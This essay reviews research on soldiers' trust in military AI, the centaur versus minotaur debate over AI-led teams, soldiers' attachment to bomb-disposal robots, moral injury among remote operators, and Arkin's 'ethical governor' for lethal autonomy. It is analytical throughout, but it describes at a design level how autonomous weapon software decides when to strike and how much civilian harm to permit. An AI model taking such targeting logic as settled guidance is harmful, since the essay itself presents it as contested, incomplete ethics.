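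Kahn and colleagues interpret the last row as algorithm aversion and conclude that cadets were as reluctant as civilians to accept good advice. This is doubtful, because the table seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine experimental conditions, about 524 trials should have included AI advice, and the table is based on 516, which is nearly all of them. A cadet who had already given the right answer would then count as "rejecting" right advice by keeping it. Since cadets did well in practice, most probably had nothing to correct.

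The researchers acknowledge that people may keep an answer because they are confident in it, not because they distrust the machine. They also couldn't measure errors of omission, because participants never had a chance to act without a recommendation. This is a serious gap in applying the result to robots, because a dispatcher with several vehicles depends heavily on alerts.

The groups differed in other ways too. The civilians took the test in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, and came from nine countries. Fewer than half of the invited cadets took part. The finding that these cadets were better at resisting wrong advice seems fairly solid, but the comparison doesn't show why they were.

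### What senior officers say they trust

*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports a survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. Most were between 36 and 55, and the American military will draw its future generals and admirals from this group. Each officer read short scenarios about a large war in which the US Army used a new AI technology. The scenarios varied nine features at random, including the technology's purpose, precision and autonomy, how many civilians it killed, how many soldiers it saved, and who regulated it. This design, called a *conjoint experiment*, lets a researcher estimate how much each feature matters.

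The officers rated their trust from one to five, which Lushenko converted to a scale from 0 to 1. Trust averaged 0.59 for fully autonomous technology and 0.68 for a mixture of human and machine control. On the original scale, those averages are about 3.4 and 3.7, a real but modest difference. Trust was also lower for manual operation than for the mixture, so it didn't simply rise with the amount of human control.

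Civilian deaths had the largest effect on trust. Technology that killed the most civilians scored 0.31 lower than technology that killed two or fewer, while full autonomy lowered trust by only 0.09 compared with mixed control. Precision mattered somewhat more than autonomy, with trust rising from 0.59 at moderate precision to 0.70 at the highest. International regulation also increased trust.

Lushenko defines trust as deciding to use a technology because one expects it to perform reliably, which is performance trust. But a weapon can perform as expected and still kill many civilians. The officers' ratings seem to include a moral judgement, even though the scenario was about a machine.

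Lushenko (2024) wrote in *Trust but verify*, an earlier summary of the survey, that service members question the merits of teaming up with machines. One officer wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is." On average, though, even full autonomy scored slightly above the middle of the scale, which suggests caution more than refusal.

Younger people seem to feel similarly. In *Artificial Intelligence and U.S. Military Cadets' Attitudes About Future War* (2024), Lushenko and Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University, challenged the assumption that junior personnel will readily trust AI. Kahn and colleagues cite the study as evidence that people in the military may trust AI in theory but have a "conservative understanding of the appropriate use and oversight of AI". The West Point cadets were more likely than civilians to find AI exciting, and also more likely to worry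 about its dangers.

### Centaurs and minotaurs

All of these studies treat the machine as an adviser or a tool. The military analyst Paul Scharre coined the term *centaur warfighting* for teams that combine human judgement with a machine's speed and sensors. The term implies that a person is in charge, since a centaur has a human head.

Sparrow and Henschke (2023), in *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs*, expect that in many teams an AI will choose the goals or targets and people will do the physical work. They call these *minotaur* teams, after the creature with a bull's head on a human body.

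Their argument starts from the claim that "AI heads are still better than robot bodies". Software can combine pictures from drones, satellites and helmet cameras and identify enemy equipment almost immediately. But robots still struggle in mud, forests and rubble, and they can't easily load a gun, build a defensive position or clear a house. An army that gives each job to whoever does it best may therefore have machines do the planning and people do the physical work.

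Some civilian workers already follow instructions from software. In Amazon's warehouses, software shows workers on handheld devices what to fetch and where to find it. The software also determines where goods are stored, to save collection time, so workers couldn't find them without it.

Sparrow and Henschke then explain how advice could turn into orders. The US Army was developing an infantry headset to display tactical information and was interested in adding target detection and an AI assistant. At first, a soldier would treat the assistant's warnings as advice. But the assistant would draw on sensors he couldn't see and would usually be right. Once it was good enough, a soldier who overruled it would endanger the people next to him. His comrades and superiors would come to expect him to comply, even though nobody had formally put the AI in command.

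Speed would also favor minotaur teams, because a team that waits for human decisions may lose to one that doesn't. Sparrow and Henschke also argue on moral grounds that minotaur teams will save soldiers' lives if machines choose targets faster and make fewer mistakes about who is on which side. A country fighting a just war, they argue, has strong reasons to want the more effective force.

They think some existing centaurs are really minotaurs. Scharre's example of a centaur is an American gun system that shoots down rockets and mortar shells, with an operator who must authorise each engagement. If the operator almost never refuses, the machine is making the decision.

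### The case against the minotaur

One objection Sparrow and Henschke themselves discuss is that a machine wouldn't care about the soldiers it commands. They divide this into the fear that an AI would waste lives and the belief that a machine shouldn't gamble with human lives at all. Evidence from battles could eventually ease the first worry, but not the second.

Immanuel Kant's principle that we must never treat people merely as a means supports the second worry, since it is hard to see how a machine could respect soldiers in this way. Another version of the worry comes from the republican tradition in political philosophy, which holds that people aren't free while they are subject to someone's arbitrary power. A machine can't take part in the exchange of reasons that would make its power less arbitrary.

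Sparrow and Henschke reply that human commanders also use soldiers for larger purposes, and that soldiers consent to this when they enlist. The point about consent is weaker than it looks, because someone who agreed to obey human officers hasn't necessarily agreed to obey software, and a conscript may have agreed to neither. Sparrow and Henschke still feel that something is wrong with letting a machine send people to their deaths, because it suggests that machines matter more than people. They conclude that the central conflict is between respect for persons and the number of lives saved.

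Their practical case also has gaps. They expect machines to reduce friendly fire, but the friendly fire in the Patriot accidents began with a machine's mistake. The argument works only if the AI can tell friend from enemy better than people can in a real battle. If soldiers are used to obeying it, its remaining mistakes will be harder to catch.

They also rely on automation bias to explain why soldiers would stop questioning the AI. The West Point cadets rejected most of the AI's wrong advice, but they could see the aircraft for themselves. A soldier whose headset warns of someone behind a wall can't check the warning, so the experiment doesn't refute the prediction. It does suggest that soldiers would keep more of their independence when they can see what the AI is describing.

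Robot bodies have improved since 2023, at least for driving. The Lava regiment's supply vehicle and the four vehicles at Fort Knox did jobs that Sparrow and Henschke thought would stay difficult for robots. People still have to load and repair the robots, and a vehicle that can follow a track can't necessarily clear a building.

Radio jamming may be a bigger obstacle. If the AI runs on a distant computer, an enemy can jam the link and cut the soldiers off from it. Soldiers who know the purpose of their mission can carry on, as the scattered paratroopers did in Sicily, but this would be much harder for soldiers who have only ever received the next instruction from a headset. An army with minotaur teams would therefore still need to explain the purpose of each mission to its soldiers.

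Sparrow and Henschke concede that the contrast between minotaurs and centaurs is "undoubtedly overdrawn". A squad led by an AI is a minotaur on its own, but part of a centaur if a human captain commands the AI. The same dispatcher can also be in both kinds of team. He directs his supply vehicles by setting their routes, but software directs his attention if he answers their alerts in the order it queues them.

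### Following a machine into danger

Whether soldiers would follow a machine depends on what following it involves. Going where a headset directs you under fire is far riskier than taking an AI's advice about an aircraft in an experiment, where bad advice does the participant no harm.

Suppose an AI tells a squad to approach a farm from the left because a drone has seen a machine gun on the right. The corporal notices freshly turned earth on the left and suspects mines. If the AI is only an adviser, he can stop the squad and report what he has seen. If it is in command, he needs to know whether he may refuse, and whether the AI will consider his report, as a good lieutenant would, and change the plan. None of the studies described here put soldiers in this position.

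An order like this also requires moral trust. A soldier who obeys a dangerous order has to believe that his commander isn't risking his life for very little. An AI can't value his life, so he would have to trust the people who set its goals and decided how much risk it may accept. Soldiers would probably follow a machine's directions more willingly if a named officer had adopted the plan and they could reach that officer.

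Surveys can measure soldiers' attitudes to trusting or following robots, but they can't predict what soldiers will do. Lushenko's scenarios told officers how precise a technology was and how many people it would kill, which a platoon sergeant has to guess. People in a survey also know that nobody will act on their answers, and some may give the answer they think their profession expects.

The surveys also largely leave out the corporals and sergeants who would work with the robots every day. The American surveys cover cadets and senior officers. In Australia, *Risks and Benefits of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Galliott and Wyatt) reports a 2019 survey of officer cadets and midshipmen, and *Empirical Data on Attitudes Toward Autonomous Systems* (Galliott, Baggiarini and Rupka, 2025) also draws on answers from cadets at the Australian Defence Force Academy.

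Behaviour at the front is better evidence, though it can be hard to interpret. Some wounded Ukrainians refuse to leave on a robot. They could be showing algorithm aversion, but lying on a slow vehicle in open ground, with drones overhead, may be as dangerous as they think. To know whether they trust robots too little, one would need to compare their chances of survival on the vehicle with their chances if they stayed or if comrades carried them.

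### Can training improve calibration?

In the cadet experiment, Kahn and colleagues compared people who attend West Point with people who don't. They didn't train anyone, and they acknowledge that they can't prove training caused the difference. Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) is therefore more hopeful than the experiment justifies.

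The researchers' own analysis gives some reason to doubt that lessons about AI explain why the cadets did better. The cadets knew more about AI than the civilians, but a person's background in AI didn't significantly predict whether they followed wrong advice, and the cadets still did better after the researchers allowed for that background. Military training in general might explain the difference, or West Point may admit people who are harder to sway, or the cadets may have taken a military task more seriously.

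Soldiers can practise with robots instead of taking lessons. Around 2020 the US Army sent a platoon of robots to Fort Carson in Colorado, where soldiers trained with them every day for six weeks, according to FedScoop. Other soldiers practised in a computer simulation. At about the same time, Margarita Konaev of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology found little Pentagon-funded research on whether people trusted these systems.

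Familiarity may not be enough, and it could make soldiers less watchful. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varies. Soldiers learn to stop checking a robot that works perfectly for six weeks. Trainers could deliberately include failures, such as an out-of-date map or a false "track clear" report, so that soldiers learn when the robot goes wrong. Kahn and colleagues also cite research suggesting that the most effective designs encourage people to verify output independently.

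An army could test this fairly cheaply. It could randomly assign half of a group of soldiers to practise with a robot that sometimes fails, and the rest with one that always works. Both groups would then do the same supply runs with a robot they hadn't used before. That robot would need to give plenty of good advice as well as bad, because if all its advice were bad, a soldier who always ignored it would get a perfect score.

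## Do soldiers grow attached to robots, and what does fighting through them do to soldiers?

Soldiers who practise with one robot for weeks learn where it fails, and they may also become fond of it. Some researchers worry that this attachment could lead a soldier to risk his life to save the robot, or to hesitate to send it on the dangerous tasks the army bought it for.

In the best-known story of attachment to a robot, a US Navy bomb-disposal technician carried a box into a repair shop near Baghdad in January 2005. The box held the pieces of a robot he had named Scooby-Doo, which a roadside bomb had blown up. Marine Master Sergeant Ted Bogosh, who ran the shop, offered him a new one, but the technician was visibly upset and wanted Scooby-Doo back. Kolb (2012), in *Soldier and Robot Interaction in Combat Environments*, retells the story from a press report and then tries to find out how common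 such feelings are.

### What bomb-disposal personnel said

For *The Quiet Professional*, Carpenter (2013) interviewed 23 American bomb-disposal personnel about the robots they drove every day. Each session took about an hour, starting with a questionnaire about their service and earlier experience of robots, followed by about 40 minutes of open conversation. She asked them to define a robot at the start and again at the end to see whether their answers changed. She and a colleague coded the transcripts separately and compared results. Because she found her volunteers through social media, flyers and military contacts, the interviews show the range of what operators feel but not how common each feeling is.

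All 23 of Carpenter's interviewees defined a robot as a tool, a machine or a mechanical system, but many had named theirs. A sergeant she calls Brady had a Talon named Elly, and coaxed it with "C'mon honey" while it pulled a bomb apart. Another operator chose Fido because he looked after the robot as he would a dog. Connor's crew slept in their truck five or six nights a week with the robot in the centre aisle, and the youngest of them named it Danielle so that he'd have "a woman to cuddle with at night". After Danielle blew up, the crew voted on names for its replacements. Jed, a senior Navy man, remembered that his younger team named their robots and his older team never got round to it.

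Jed said that losing a robot made him angry at whoever had blown it up, relieved that it wasn't him, and a little melancholy. Part of the anger was practical, since without the robot "you're one step closer to having to get out of the truck yourself". Ben felt some loss too, but far less than he would feel for a wounded friend. The day after a bomb destroyed a friend's robot, someone put up a sign with the friend's name and the words "Why did you kill me? Why?"

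Others mostly felt irritation. Aaron said that if his team felt anything towards a robot, it was anger and frustration, because the machines lost their radio link and occasionally spun in circles for no reason he could find.

There is much less evidence for the stories of robot funerals. Armstrong's University of Washington press release, *Emotional attachment to robots could affect outcome on battlefield*, quotes Carpenter as saying that operators would add "poor little guy" after complaining about a lost robot, "or they'd say they had a funeral for it". She didn't say how many had held one, or how seriously they meant it. Business Insider then put the funerals in a headline, *Some Soldiers Are So Attached To Their Battle Robots They Hold Funerals*. In *Soldiers on Reddit talk about relationships with their robots*, Schroeder found accounts of funerals online, alongside complaints that robots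 were a nuisance. Some of these ceremonies probably took place, but Ben's story suggests that at least some were jokes.

### What a larger survey found

Kolb, who had led an American missile platoon, expected soldiers to bond with their robots, and to bond more strongly in combat. In September 2011 he put a questionnaire online and advertised it on the US Army's internal web portal. More than 700 people answered at least part of it, and 78% of them had worked with a robot.

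| | Mainly used drones | Mainly used ground robots |
|---|---|---|
| Had named the robot | 26% | 42% |
| Had given it a rank | 4% | 9% |
| Had given it a medal or badge | 5% | 9% |
| Said armies should treat robots as equipment | 67% | 63% |
| Would be "not sorry at all" to lose it in combat | 39% | 42% |
| Would be very or extremely sad | 11% | 9% |

People who used ground robots named them more often but were no sadder at the thought of losing them, so naming a robot is poor evidence that someone would grieve for it. Naming isn't unique to robots, since 58% of everyone surveyed had named a car, truck, boat or weapon, while only 34% of robot users had named their robot. Most of the robots' names weren't human. Twenty-six people had picked Johnny 5, the robot hero of the film *Short Circuit*, who looks a lot like a PackBot.

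Kolb also asked about human teammates, and 81% of respondents said they would be very sad or completely devastated if the one they liked best were wounded, compared with 41% for the one they liked least. Even the lower figure is far above the 11% of robot users who said they would feel very or extremely sad about a destroyed robot. Kolb concluded that most soldiers don't bond with robots. He had predicted the opposite, which makes the result more convincing.

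One exception was a group of sixteen people who had given their robot a name, a rank and a decoration. Half of them would be very or extremely sad to lose it, though Kolb himself says the group is too small to conclude much from.

In his data, 45% of robot users whom the enemy had attacked more than five times had named their robot and 14% had decorated it, compared with 23% and 1% of those who had never used one in a combat zone. Danger may have strengthened the bond, but its effect is hard to isolate because people in combat zones also used a different mix of machines. The Talon, a ground robot, was the main machine for 29% of those who had used robots in combat and for 19% of robot users overall, and people name ground robots more often in general.

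Respondents could add comments, and 326 did. Kolb counted 43 who insisted that robots are only tools. One said he owed his life to around 30 robots that bombs had hit in his place, and found each loss sad but also "a happy event" because nobody on his team had died. Another called a robot the best team member you could have, then said he wanted to beat an old PackBot when it acted up.

Both studies rely on what people say about their own feelings. Kolb thinks many respondents guessed what he was looking for and wanted to state that robots aren't equal to humans. Carpenter's interviewees work in a profession that trains people to put emotions aside until the job is done. Both groups may therefore have understated their attachment. Only 9% of Kolb's respondents who gave a specialty worked in bomb disposal, so stronger feelings among the people who depend on robots most could also be lost in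 his averages. Still, his main finding would be reversed only if a great many soldiers who answered "not sorry at all" in fact felt strong grief.

### Seeing a character that isn't there

Kolb draws on a theory by the psychologist Nicholas Epley and colleagues that people are more likely to attribute human traits to things when knowledge about humans comes readily to mind and seems to apply, when they want to deal with the thing effectively, and when they lack company. Carpenter's interviews include examples of all three. Jed said that a robot is not like a hammer because you see it moving around "seemingly on its own". Brady had learned the quirks of his robot's controls and needed some way to think about them, and the crew that slept beside Danielle was lonely.

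People can respond socially to a robot even when they know it is only a machine. In Center for the Study of the Drone's *The Professor of Robot Love*, Carpenter recalls watching professional roboticists at a conference respond this way to a robot that approached them, as she had done herself, and then laugh about it. Her dissertation uses Clifford Nass and Youngme Moon's term *ethopoeia* for treating a machine as a person while knowing that the machine doesn't warrant it.

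Some operators said they could tell from a robot's movements which person was driving it, so the character they saw in it was a colleague's. That explanation doesn't apply when software drives the robot. In the imaginary case from Hepworth and colleagues, the supply vehicle seems loyal to the platoon sergeant but is only following a familiar radio beacon. This quirk comes from its *reward function*, the formula that scores its choices during training, but soldiers who see a bond may start treating the vehicle like the platoon's dog.

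Mistaking the vehicle's following for loyalty matters once soldiers act on it. If the sergeant hands his beacon to a corporal and walks off to check a bridge, soldiers who believe the vehicle is loyal to him will expect it to go with him, perhaps with his ammunition on board, but it may well stay with the beacon. It might also follow an enemy who captures the beacon. A unit could find this out in ten minutes by swapping beacons and watching what happens. Soldiers can still call the vehicle loyal, as long as they know what it will follow.

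### Would soldiers die for a robot, or refuse to spend one?

Neither study contains a case of a soldier who risked his life out of affection for a robot, but soldiers do take risks to get robots back. Jeremy, an Army team leader, told Carpenter that when a robot lost its connection or got tangled in the line to an explosive charge, somebody might have to walk out and recover it. The bomb is just as dangerous to that soldier whether he goes out of affection or because the team has no other robot. The remedy is to have a rule about when to abandon a robot and to carry a spare.

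There is a little more evidence for the worry about hesitation. Carpenter told Armstrong that "if you feel emotionally attached to something, it will affect your decision-making", but her own interviewees told her that it hadn't affected theirs. Brady came closest to agreeing with her. Asked whether danger to a robot had ever affected his decisions, he said "yes and no". After four months with one robot, he didn't want to have to learn another, which is a reason to take care of a tool, but he would always send the robot before a person.

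Kolb describes a harder choice that someone put to him at the RAND Corporation in 2010. A squad leader must send either a robot or a soldier into a cave where enemy fighters are hiding. The robot, Sergeant Battlebot, has disarmed more than two dozen bombs in six months, and replacing it would take more than 60 days. The soldier, Private Johnson, is careless and disliked by everyone, and his replacement would arrive within 24 hours.

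Most of the pressure on the squad leader in the story comes from the supply system, although the story is meant to test affection. Two dozen bombs in six months is about four a month, so a squad without its robot for 60 days would meet about eight bombs that a person might have to approach. Even a squad leader with no attachment to the robot could worry about that. He should still send it, since Johnson's life is at stake now and the squad can ask for help with later bombs or go round them. If armies want leaders to sacrifice robots readily, delivering replacements within a day would probably help more than warning leaders about their feelings.

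Carpenter's interviewees drove machines that look like small tanks, and most of the robot users in Kolb's survey worked mainly with drones. In ISPR's *Our evolving relationships with robots*, Carpenter asks whether robots shaped like people or animals might cause a split second's hesitation, but leaves the question open. An army could test this in an exercise by giving some crews the same robot for two months and others a different one each day. It could then time how long each crew took to send the robot towards a mock bomb and count how many people left cover to rescue it.

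Carpenter's interviewees said that whether they named a robot depended partly on how much time they had spent with it. Heavy robot losses in Ukraine therefore probably limit attachment without the need for a rule.

### What attachment is good for

The operator who named his robot Fido kept it clean, charged its batteries and stowed it safely, because if it failed "it was your turn". Affection and self-interest both led him to do what the army wanted. Familiarity also improves driving. Operators described robots as extensions of their hands, and an operator who knows that the left track pulls slightly will place the gripper more accurately. The jokes about Danielle also helped morale.

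Soldiers can grow attached to a robot without believing that it has feelings, and the attachment may well come mostly from familiarity. An army that wanted the benefits of attachment could keep crews with the same machine where losses allow, and let them paint what they like on it.

But feeling that a robot is one's own hands has a drawback. Carpenter says in the ISPR interview that operators sometimes blamed themselves when a robot failed, even when the fault was mechanical. A crew reviewing the robot's log together could at least show an operator that the radio cut out before he made any mistake, but an operator working alone would lack that support.

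### Cohesion with fewer people

Jed said that after a mission everyone on his teams gathered, and those who had stayed behind asked whether the others could have done anything differently. Once they had agreed on what happened, the joking started. These sessions both improved tactics and relieved stress.

A unit that replaces people with robots has fewer people to hold such a conversation. How much this matters depends on why soldiers fight, an old dispute that Kolb reviews. Leonard Wong and colleagues, writing about the Iraq war, argued that soldiers fight mainly for one another, which is called *social cohesion*. Robert MacCoun and colleagues replied that *task cohesion*, a shared commitment to the job, matters more. On MacCoun's view, a small crew with good robots may fight as well as a large one. But if Wong is right, soldiers in an infantry company of 100 that does a battlegroup's work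 have lost part of their reason to keep fighting, however much firepower the machines add.

Gérard de Boisboissel, a research engineer at the research centre of Saint-Cyr, the French army's officer academy, takes a view closer to Wong's in *Le comportement du fantassin dans le combat robotisé*. Building on a study of behaviour under fire by Michel Goya, a French officer, he argues that robots add nothing to group spirit and may weaken it. Soldiers under fire bunch together for protection and comfort, and their leader's voice often helps a frightened man regain his composure. A robot can shield him or relay the voice, but he won't gather round it as he would round a comrade.

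De Boisboissel makes an exception for a robot controlled by a friend. He thinks infantry will trust such a robot if they know its operator is nearby and in the same fight, but not if the operator is too far back to be in danger. He wants operators and infantry to spend time together outside exercises so that they feel they belong to one unit.

De Boisboissel also has a good reason for putting operators slightly behind the front line, in a robot support group close to the commander. A soldier in intense combat can attend to about seven things, and his weapon, his orders and his comrades' positions account for most of them, so he may forget the robot. The operators need to be far enough back to think and close enough for the infantry to count them as comrades. There may be no such place on a battlefield where drones attack targets several kilometres behind the front.

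### When the robot goes first

Many soldiers wait for someone else to move before they advance. De Boisboissel thinks a robot can set the pace and take the first shock, as French tanks did for the infantry in 1918. It could also improve the infantry's shooting. A soldier has to expose himself to aim carefully, so under heavy fire he tends to shoot quickly and badly. If armed robots force the enemy to take cover, the soldier has more time to aim.

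He describes actual exercises in less flattering terms. Soldiers keep turning round to see whether the robot is still behind them. At every stream or wood, they put their effort into finding out whether the machine can get through, and the unit waits for it before each new phase. He suggests that when a soldier dives into a ditch, the robot following him should stop by itself and back away to its previous position, so that the soldier doesn't have to think about it.

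The riflemen in the US Army's experimental platoon had the opposite problem and opened fire before the robots had drawn the enemy's first shots. Both accounts suggest that infantry have trouble coordinating their timing with robots, but the American soldiers were impatient, whereas the French essay predicts that soldiers will be dependent. The difference may depend on whether the robots were supporting the riflemen or leading them.

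De Boisboissel also warns that soldiers in a disorderly retreat may run and leave the robots to cover them, since the robots are there to protect people. That might be the right decision, because losing robots is better than losing a rearguard. But it becomes dangerous if the robots' radio links fail after the last soldier has stopped watching the road. He offers all this as argument and calls for a study of how people behave under fire with and without robots.

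### Stress and moral injury at a distance

Remote operation removes some of the fear of death but leaves other kinds of strain. One is *moral injury*, lasting distress at having done, allowed or witnessed something that violates one's own moral beliefs. A person can suffer it without having been in danger. Suppose an operator is bringing a wounded man back on a slow UGV, and an enemy drone finds the vehicle on open ground. The operator sees the drone coming on camera but can't make the vehicle go any faster. Even if he is safe himself, he may go over his choice of route for years.

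Helplessness seems to be hard even for people who are used to danger. Rashad, an Army sergeant, told Carpenter that he could concentrate completely while he had a job to do. But when he sat in the back of a vehicle during an ambush, with almost nothing to do, his mind wandered to the rocket that might come through the window. An operator whose link has just failed is similarly helpless, though other people are the ones in danger.

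Kolb's survey, though only a rough guide, shows that danger doesn't fully explain how stressful soldiers find a tour. Of 428 people who had recently served in a combat zone, 31% called their latest tour very or extremely stressful. Of that 31%, 96% had come under attack at some point, compared with 88% of everyone who had deployed. Six of the nine people who found their tour "not at all stressful" had also been attacked. The survey covered soldiers in all sorts of jobs, so its figures don't give a rate for remote operators, and Kolb didn't ask about moral injury.

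An illness rate for operators would mean little without a suitable comparison. Operators might look healthy next to infantry in the same brigade because they face less danger, or ill next to office staff at home, perhaps because of night shifts. The most useful comparison would be with operators who work the same hours and drive the same machines but only carry supplies. If operators who fire weapons or evacuate the wounded did worse, the likely cause would be what they had done or seen. Researchers would also have to survey people who never visit a clinic, since a soldier who fears losing his job may not report symptoms.

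Only some of the operators in the war in Ukraine are far away and safe. Some crews, like Akim's, send their vehicles only several kilometres forward, and Russian technicians reportedly often stay near theirs. These people can face both the strain of operating robots and much of the danger that infantry face.

Soldiers also have to live with the enemy's machines. De Boisboissel points out that infantry who hear a drone can't tell whether it is watching them, guiding artillery or about to attack. He cites the 2020 war in Nagorno-Karabakh, where this constant uncertainty frightened both civilians and soldiers. Moving an army's operators to the rear doesn't spare the troops who still have to hold the ground from that fear.

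### Does distance make it easier to use force?

The political theorist Elke Schwarz warns that distance may lower the threshold for using force. Her argument is strongest for those who give the orders. The prospect of losing soldiers is one reason governments stay out of wars and commanders call off attacks. If the squad leader at the cave had only Private Johnson to send, he might decide to surround it and wait. If he has a robot, he will probably send it in, and the people inside may die in an attack that nobody would otherwise have ordered.

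For the person at the controls, the effect could run either way. A soldier who thinks he is about to be shot has to decide at once. An operator behind a wall can wait to see whether the figure at the tree line is carrying a rifle or a spade, and lose at most a vehicle if he guesses wrong. But he is also looking through a narrow camera, perhaps at the end of a long shift, and has less to fear from pressing the button. His safety gives him time, and he still has to choose to use it. (Whether the robot's own lack of pity makes matters worse is a separate question.)

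Physical distance is also a poor measure of how remote killing feels. Artillery crews have long fired at people they never see, while the operator of an armed UGV may be further from the target but watch a man's face on the screen before and after the shot.

The war in Ukraine can't show whether robots make governments more willing to start wars, because Ukraine is defending itself against an invasion, but it might show whether they make commanders more willing to order attacks. A rise in robot attacks wouldn't be enough to show this, since units have far more robots than they did a year ago and may be using them for attacks that infantry would have made anyway. A brigade could learn more by having commanders write down, before each robot attack, whether they would have ordered it if soldiers had to carry it out. If they often wouldn't have, somebody should examine what those attacks achieved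 and who was killed in them.

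## Does the lack of feeling make a robot more or less humane in war?

When a soldier operates an armed robot, his fear, anger and pity still affect the decision to fire. If software makes that decision, they no longer do. The roboticist Ronald Arkin of the Georgia Institute of Technology thinks this could make war less cruel, while his critics think it would remove one of the last restraints on killing. Their dispute is about weapons that choose human targets by themselves, but a person still aims nearly all the armed ground robots in Ukraine.

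### Arkin's case

In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Arkin starts from how badly people behave in war. He lists explanations other writers have given for war crimes, including revenge for heavy losses, frustration, poor training, unclear orders and pleasure in the power to kill. Several of these are emotions, and engineers can build a robot without them.

Arkin also argues that soldiers have a reason to shoot before they are sure of their target, because they may die if they hesitate. A robot doesn't need to survive, so it can hold its fire until it is surer. In a later essay, *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, he writes that robots could "truly assume risk on behalf of the noncombatant", which soldiers learn to do but sometimes find hard in practice.

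Arkin also expects robots to see better than people and to combine information from more sources before they fire. They could avoid *scenario fulfilment*, in which people under stress fit new information into what they already believe. He thinks this contributed to the Vincennes crew's decision to shoot down an Iranian airliner. A robot working beside soldiers could also record what they do and report crimes, which might deter some soldiers from committing them.

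Arkin concludes that robots could eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, though not perfectly. If so, there may be a moral duty to use them, because fewer civilians would die.

The point about self-protection, that a robot can wait and risk being hit, is the most convincing because it requires no great advance in software. But it applies just as well to a robot whose operator sits behind a wall, so it is a better argument for remote control than for autonomy. It is also weaker when riflemen are 50 metres behind the robot, because waiting may put them in danger.

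### What soldiers admitted in Iraq

Arkin's main evidence is a 2006 US Army survey. It covered 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines in Iraq, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Long tours in Iraq may be a minefield for mental health*. About 10% said they had mistreated civilians, by damaging property or hitting or kicking someone when it wasn't necessary. Only 47% of the soldiers and 38% of the Marines agreed that they should treat noncombatants with dignity and respect. Well over a third would allow torture in some circumstances, and 17% thought troops should treat all noncombatants as insurgents. Those with high anger were nearly twice as likely to mistreat civilians.

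Harsh opinions don't always lead to harsh conduct. An official quoted in the U.S. Army's *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings* said that the troops who had such thoughts had not acted on them. She couldn't have known that from an anonymous survey, which shows only what people were willing to admit. Most of the misconduct they admitted was far less serious than the massacres Arkin wants to prevent.

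The link between anger and misconduct may not be causal, because heavy fighting could cause both. Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues (2011) found in *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* that the frequency and intensity of combat were the strongest predictor of unethical behaviour. Post-traumatic stress no longer predicted it once they accounted for combat.

Warner and colleagues also tested training, a much cheaper remedy than a robot. Officers in one brigade in Iraq led discussions of 60 to 90 minutes with their own soldiers, using clips from films such as *Platoon* and *Black Hawk Down*. Before the training, 13.6% of 397 soldiers admitted to needlessly damaging private property, compared with 5.0% of 421 about three months afterwards. The share who would report a comrade for mistreating a civilian rose from 36.0% to 58.9%.

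The study had no untrained brigade for comparison, so the results may reflect lighter fighting, or soldiers learning which answers their officers wanted, rather than the training. Still, they suggest that Arkin gives up on soldiers too early when he calls it unrealistic to expect normal human beings to obey the laws of war amid the horror of battle. A fair test would compare his robots with well-trained soldiers.

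### The ethical governor

Arkin and his colleagues also designed software to keep a robot within the law. They called it an *ethical governor*, after the device James Watt used to keep a steam engine from running too fast. The software sits between the program that proposes an attack and the weapons that would carry it out.

The governor first turns sensor readings into simple statements, such as "the target is near a hospital". The target must be identified with a level of certainty that people set before the mission. The governor then checks the statements against a list of prohibitions from the laws of war and the mission's rules, and blocks the attack if it would break any of them. Even if the attack would break none, the governor blocks it unless the mission's rules require the robot to engage that kind of target.

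If the attack passes both checks, the governor searches for the weapon and release point that would destroy the target with the least harm to civilians. It compares the expected harm with a table of *military necessity* levels from 1 to 5. Level 1 permits no harm to civilians or their property, and level 5 permits a high degree of harm.

In one of the designers' simulations, a drone found enemy soldiers attending a funeral in a cemetery, and the governor blocked the attack because a cemetery counts as cultural property. A human pilot might have spared the mourners out of respect for their grief, but the governor applied a rule about location, which wouldn't have protected them at a funeral in an open field.

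In another test, a convoy stood near a hospital, a block of flats and a taxi. The governor selected a release point for a 500-pound bomb that left both buildings intact but might kill the people in the taxi. It tries the most effective weapon first and moves to a weaker one only if the harm is too great. In the designers' invented figures, the bomb had a 90% chance of success against a small convoy and the missile 20%, but the bomb could hurt civilians up to 2,000 feet away, compared with 20 feet for the missile. Starting with the missile might have saved the people in the taxi. The result also depends heavily on whoever sets the level of necessity, since the software allows far more destruction at level 5 than at level 2.

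The governor's largest gap is in recognising people, because its designers assumed that other software would be able to tell a fighter from a civilian. Arkin describes the work as "baby-steps", supports a moratorium on such weapons until they meet international standards, and wants them used only in narrow situations alongside soldiers. He told Hyman, a technology writer, that researchers who hand in a project like this get "little or no feedback" from the Pentagon, so it is unclear whether the military did anything with the governor.

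### Pity and the reluctance to kill

Human Rights Watch argued in 2012 that removing people from the decision to kill would also remove compassion, which can save civilians. The argument applies to enemy soldiers too. The law usually lets a soldier shoot an enemy who is washing or smoking a cigarette, but the soldier may decide not to. The Strategy Bridge's *Respect for Persons and the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons* argues that people who feel mercy can choose not to kill even when killing is permissible. A robot built only to obey the law would have no reason to spare the enemy, so it could kill people whom ordinary soldiers would have let live, without ever breaking the law.

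Nobody knows how often soldiers show this kind of restraint. After interviewing soldiers in the Second World War, the US Army historian S.L.A. Marshall claimed that only 15 to 20% of riflemen were able or willing to fire. Noel Sharkey (2012) reports this figure in a discussion of the resistance to killing, but historians have questioned how Marshall arrived at it. Even if he was right, some of the riflemen who didn't fire were probably too frightened to expose themselves, rather than merciful.

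Heller (2023), a professor of international law, gives the best answer to the argument from pity. He says the critics imagine a soldier who sees accurately, reasons well and is immune to negative emotions. Real soldiers are subject to bias, exhaustion and fear, especially in combat. Anyone who counts the people saved by compassion must also count those killed out of rage. Heller also predicts that autonomous weapons will eventually obey the law better than people ever have, though the critics can reasonably wait for evidence of this.

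Engineers could also reproduce some of the effects of mercy with rules, such as one against attacking anyone who is asleep. But a commander would have to agree in advance, probably in writing, to give up lawful targets, while a human sentry can decide not to shoot without asking permission.

### Killing without passion

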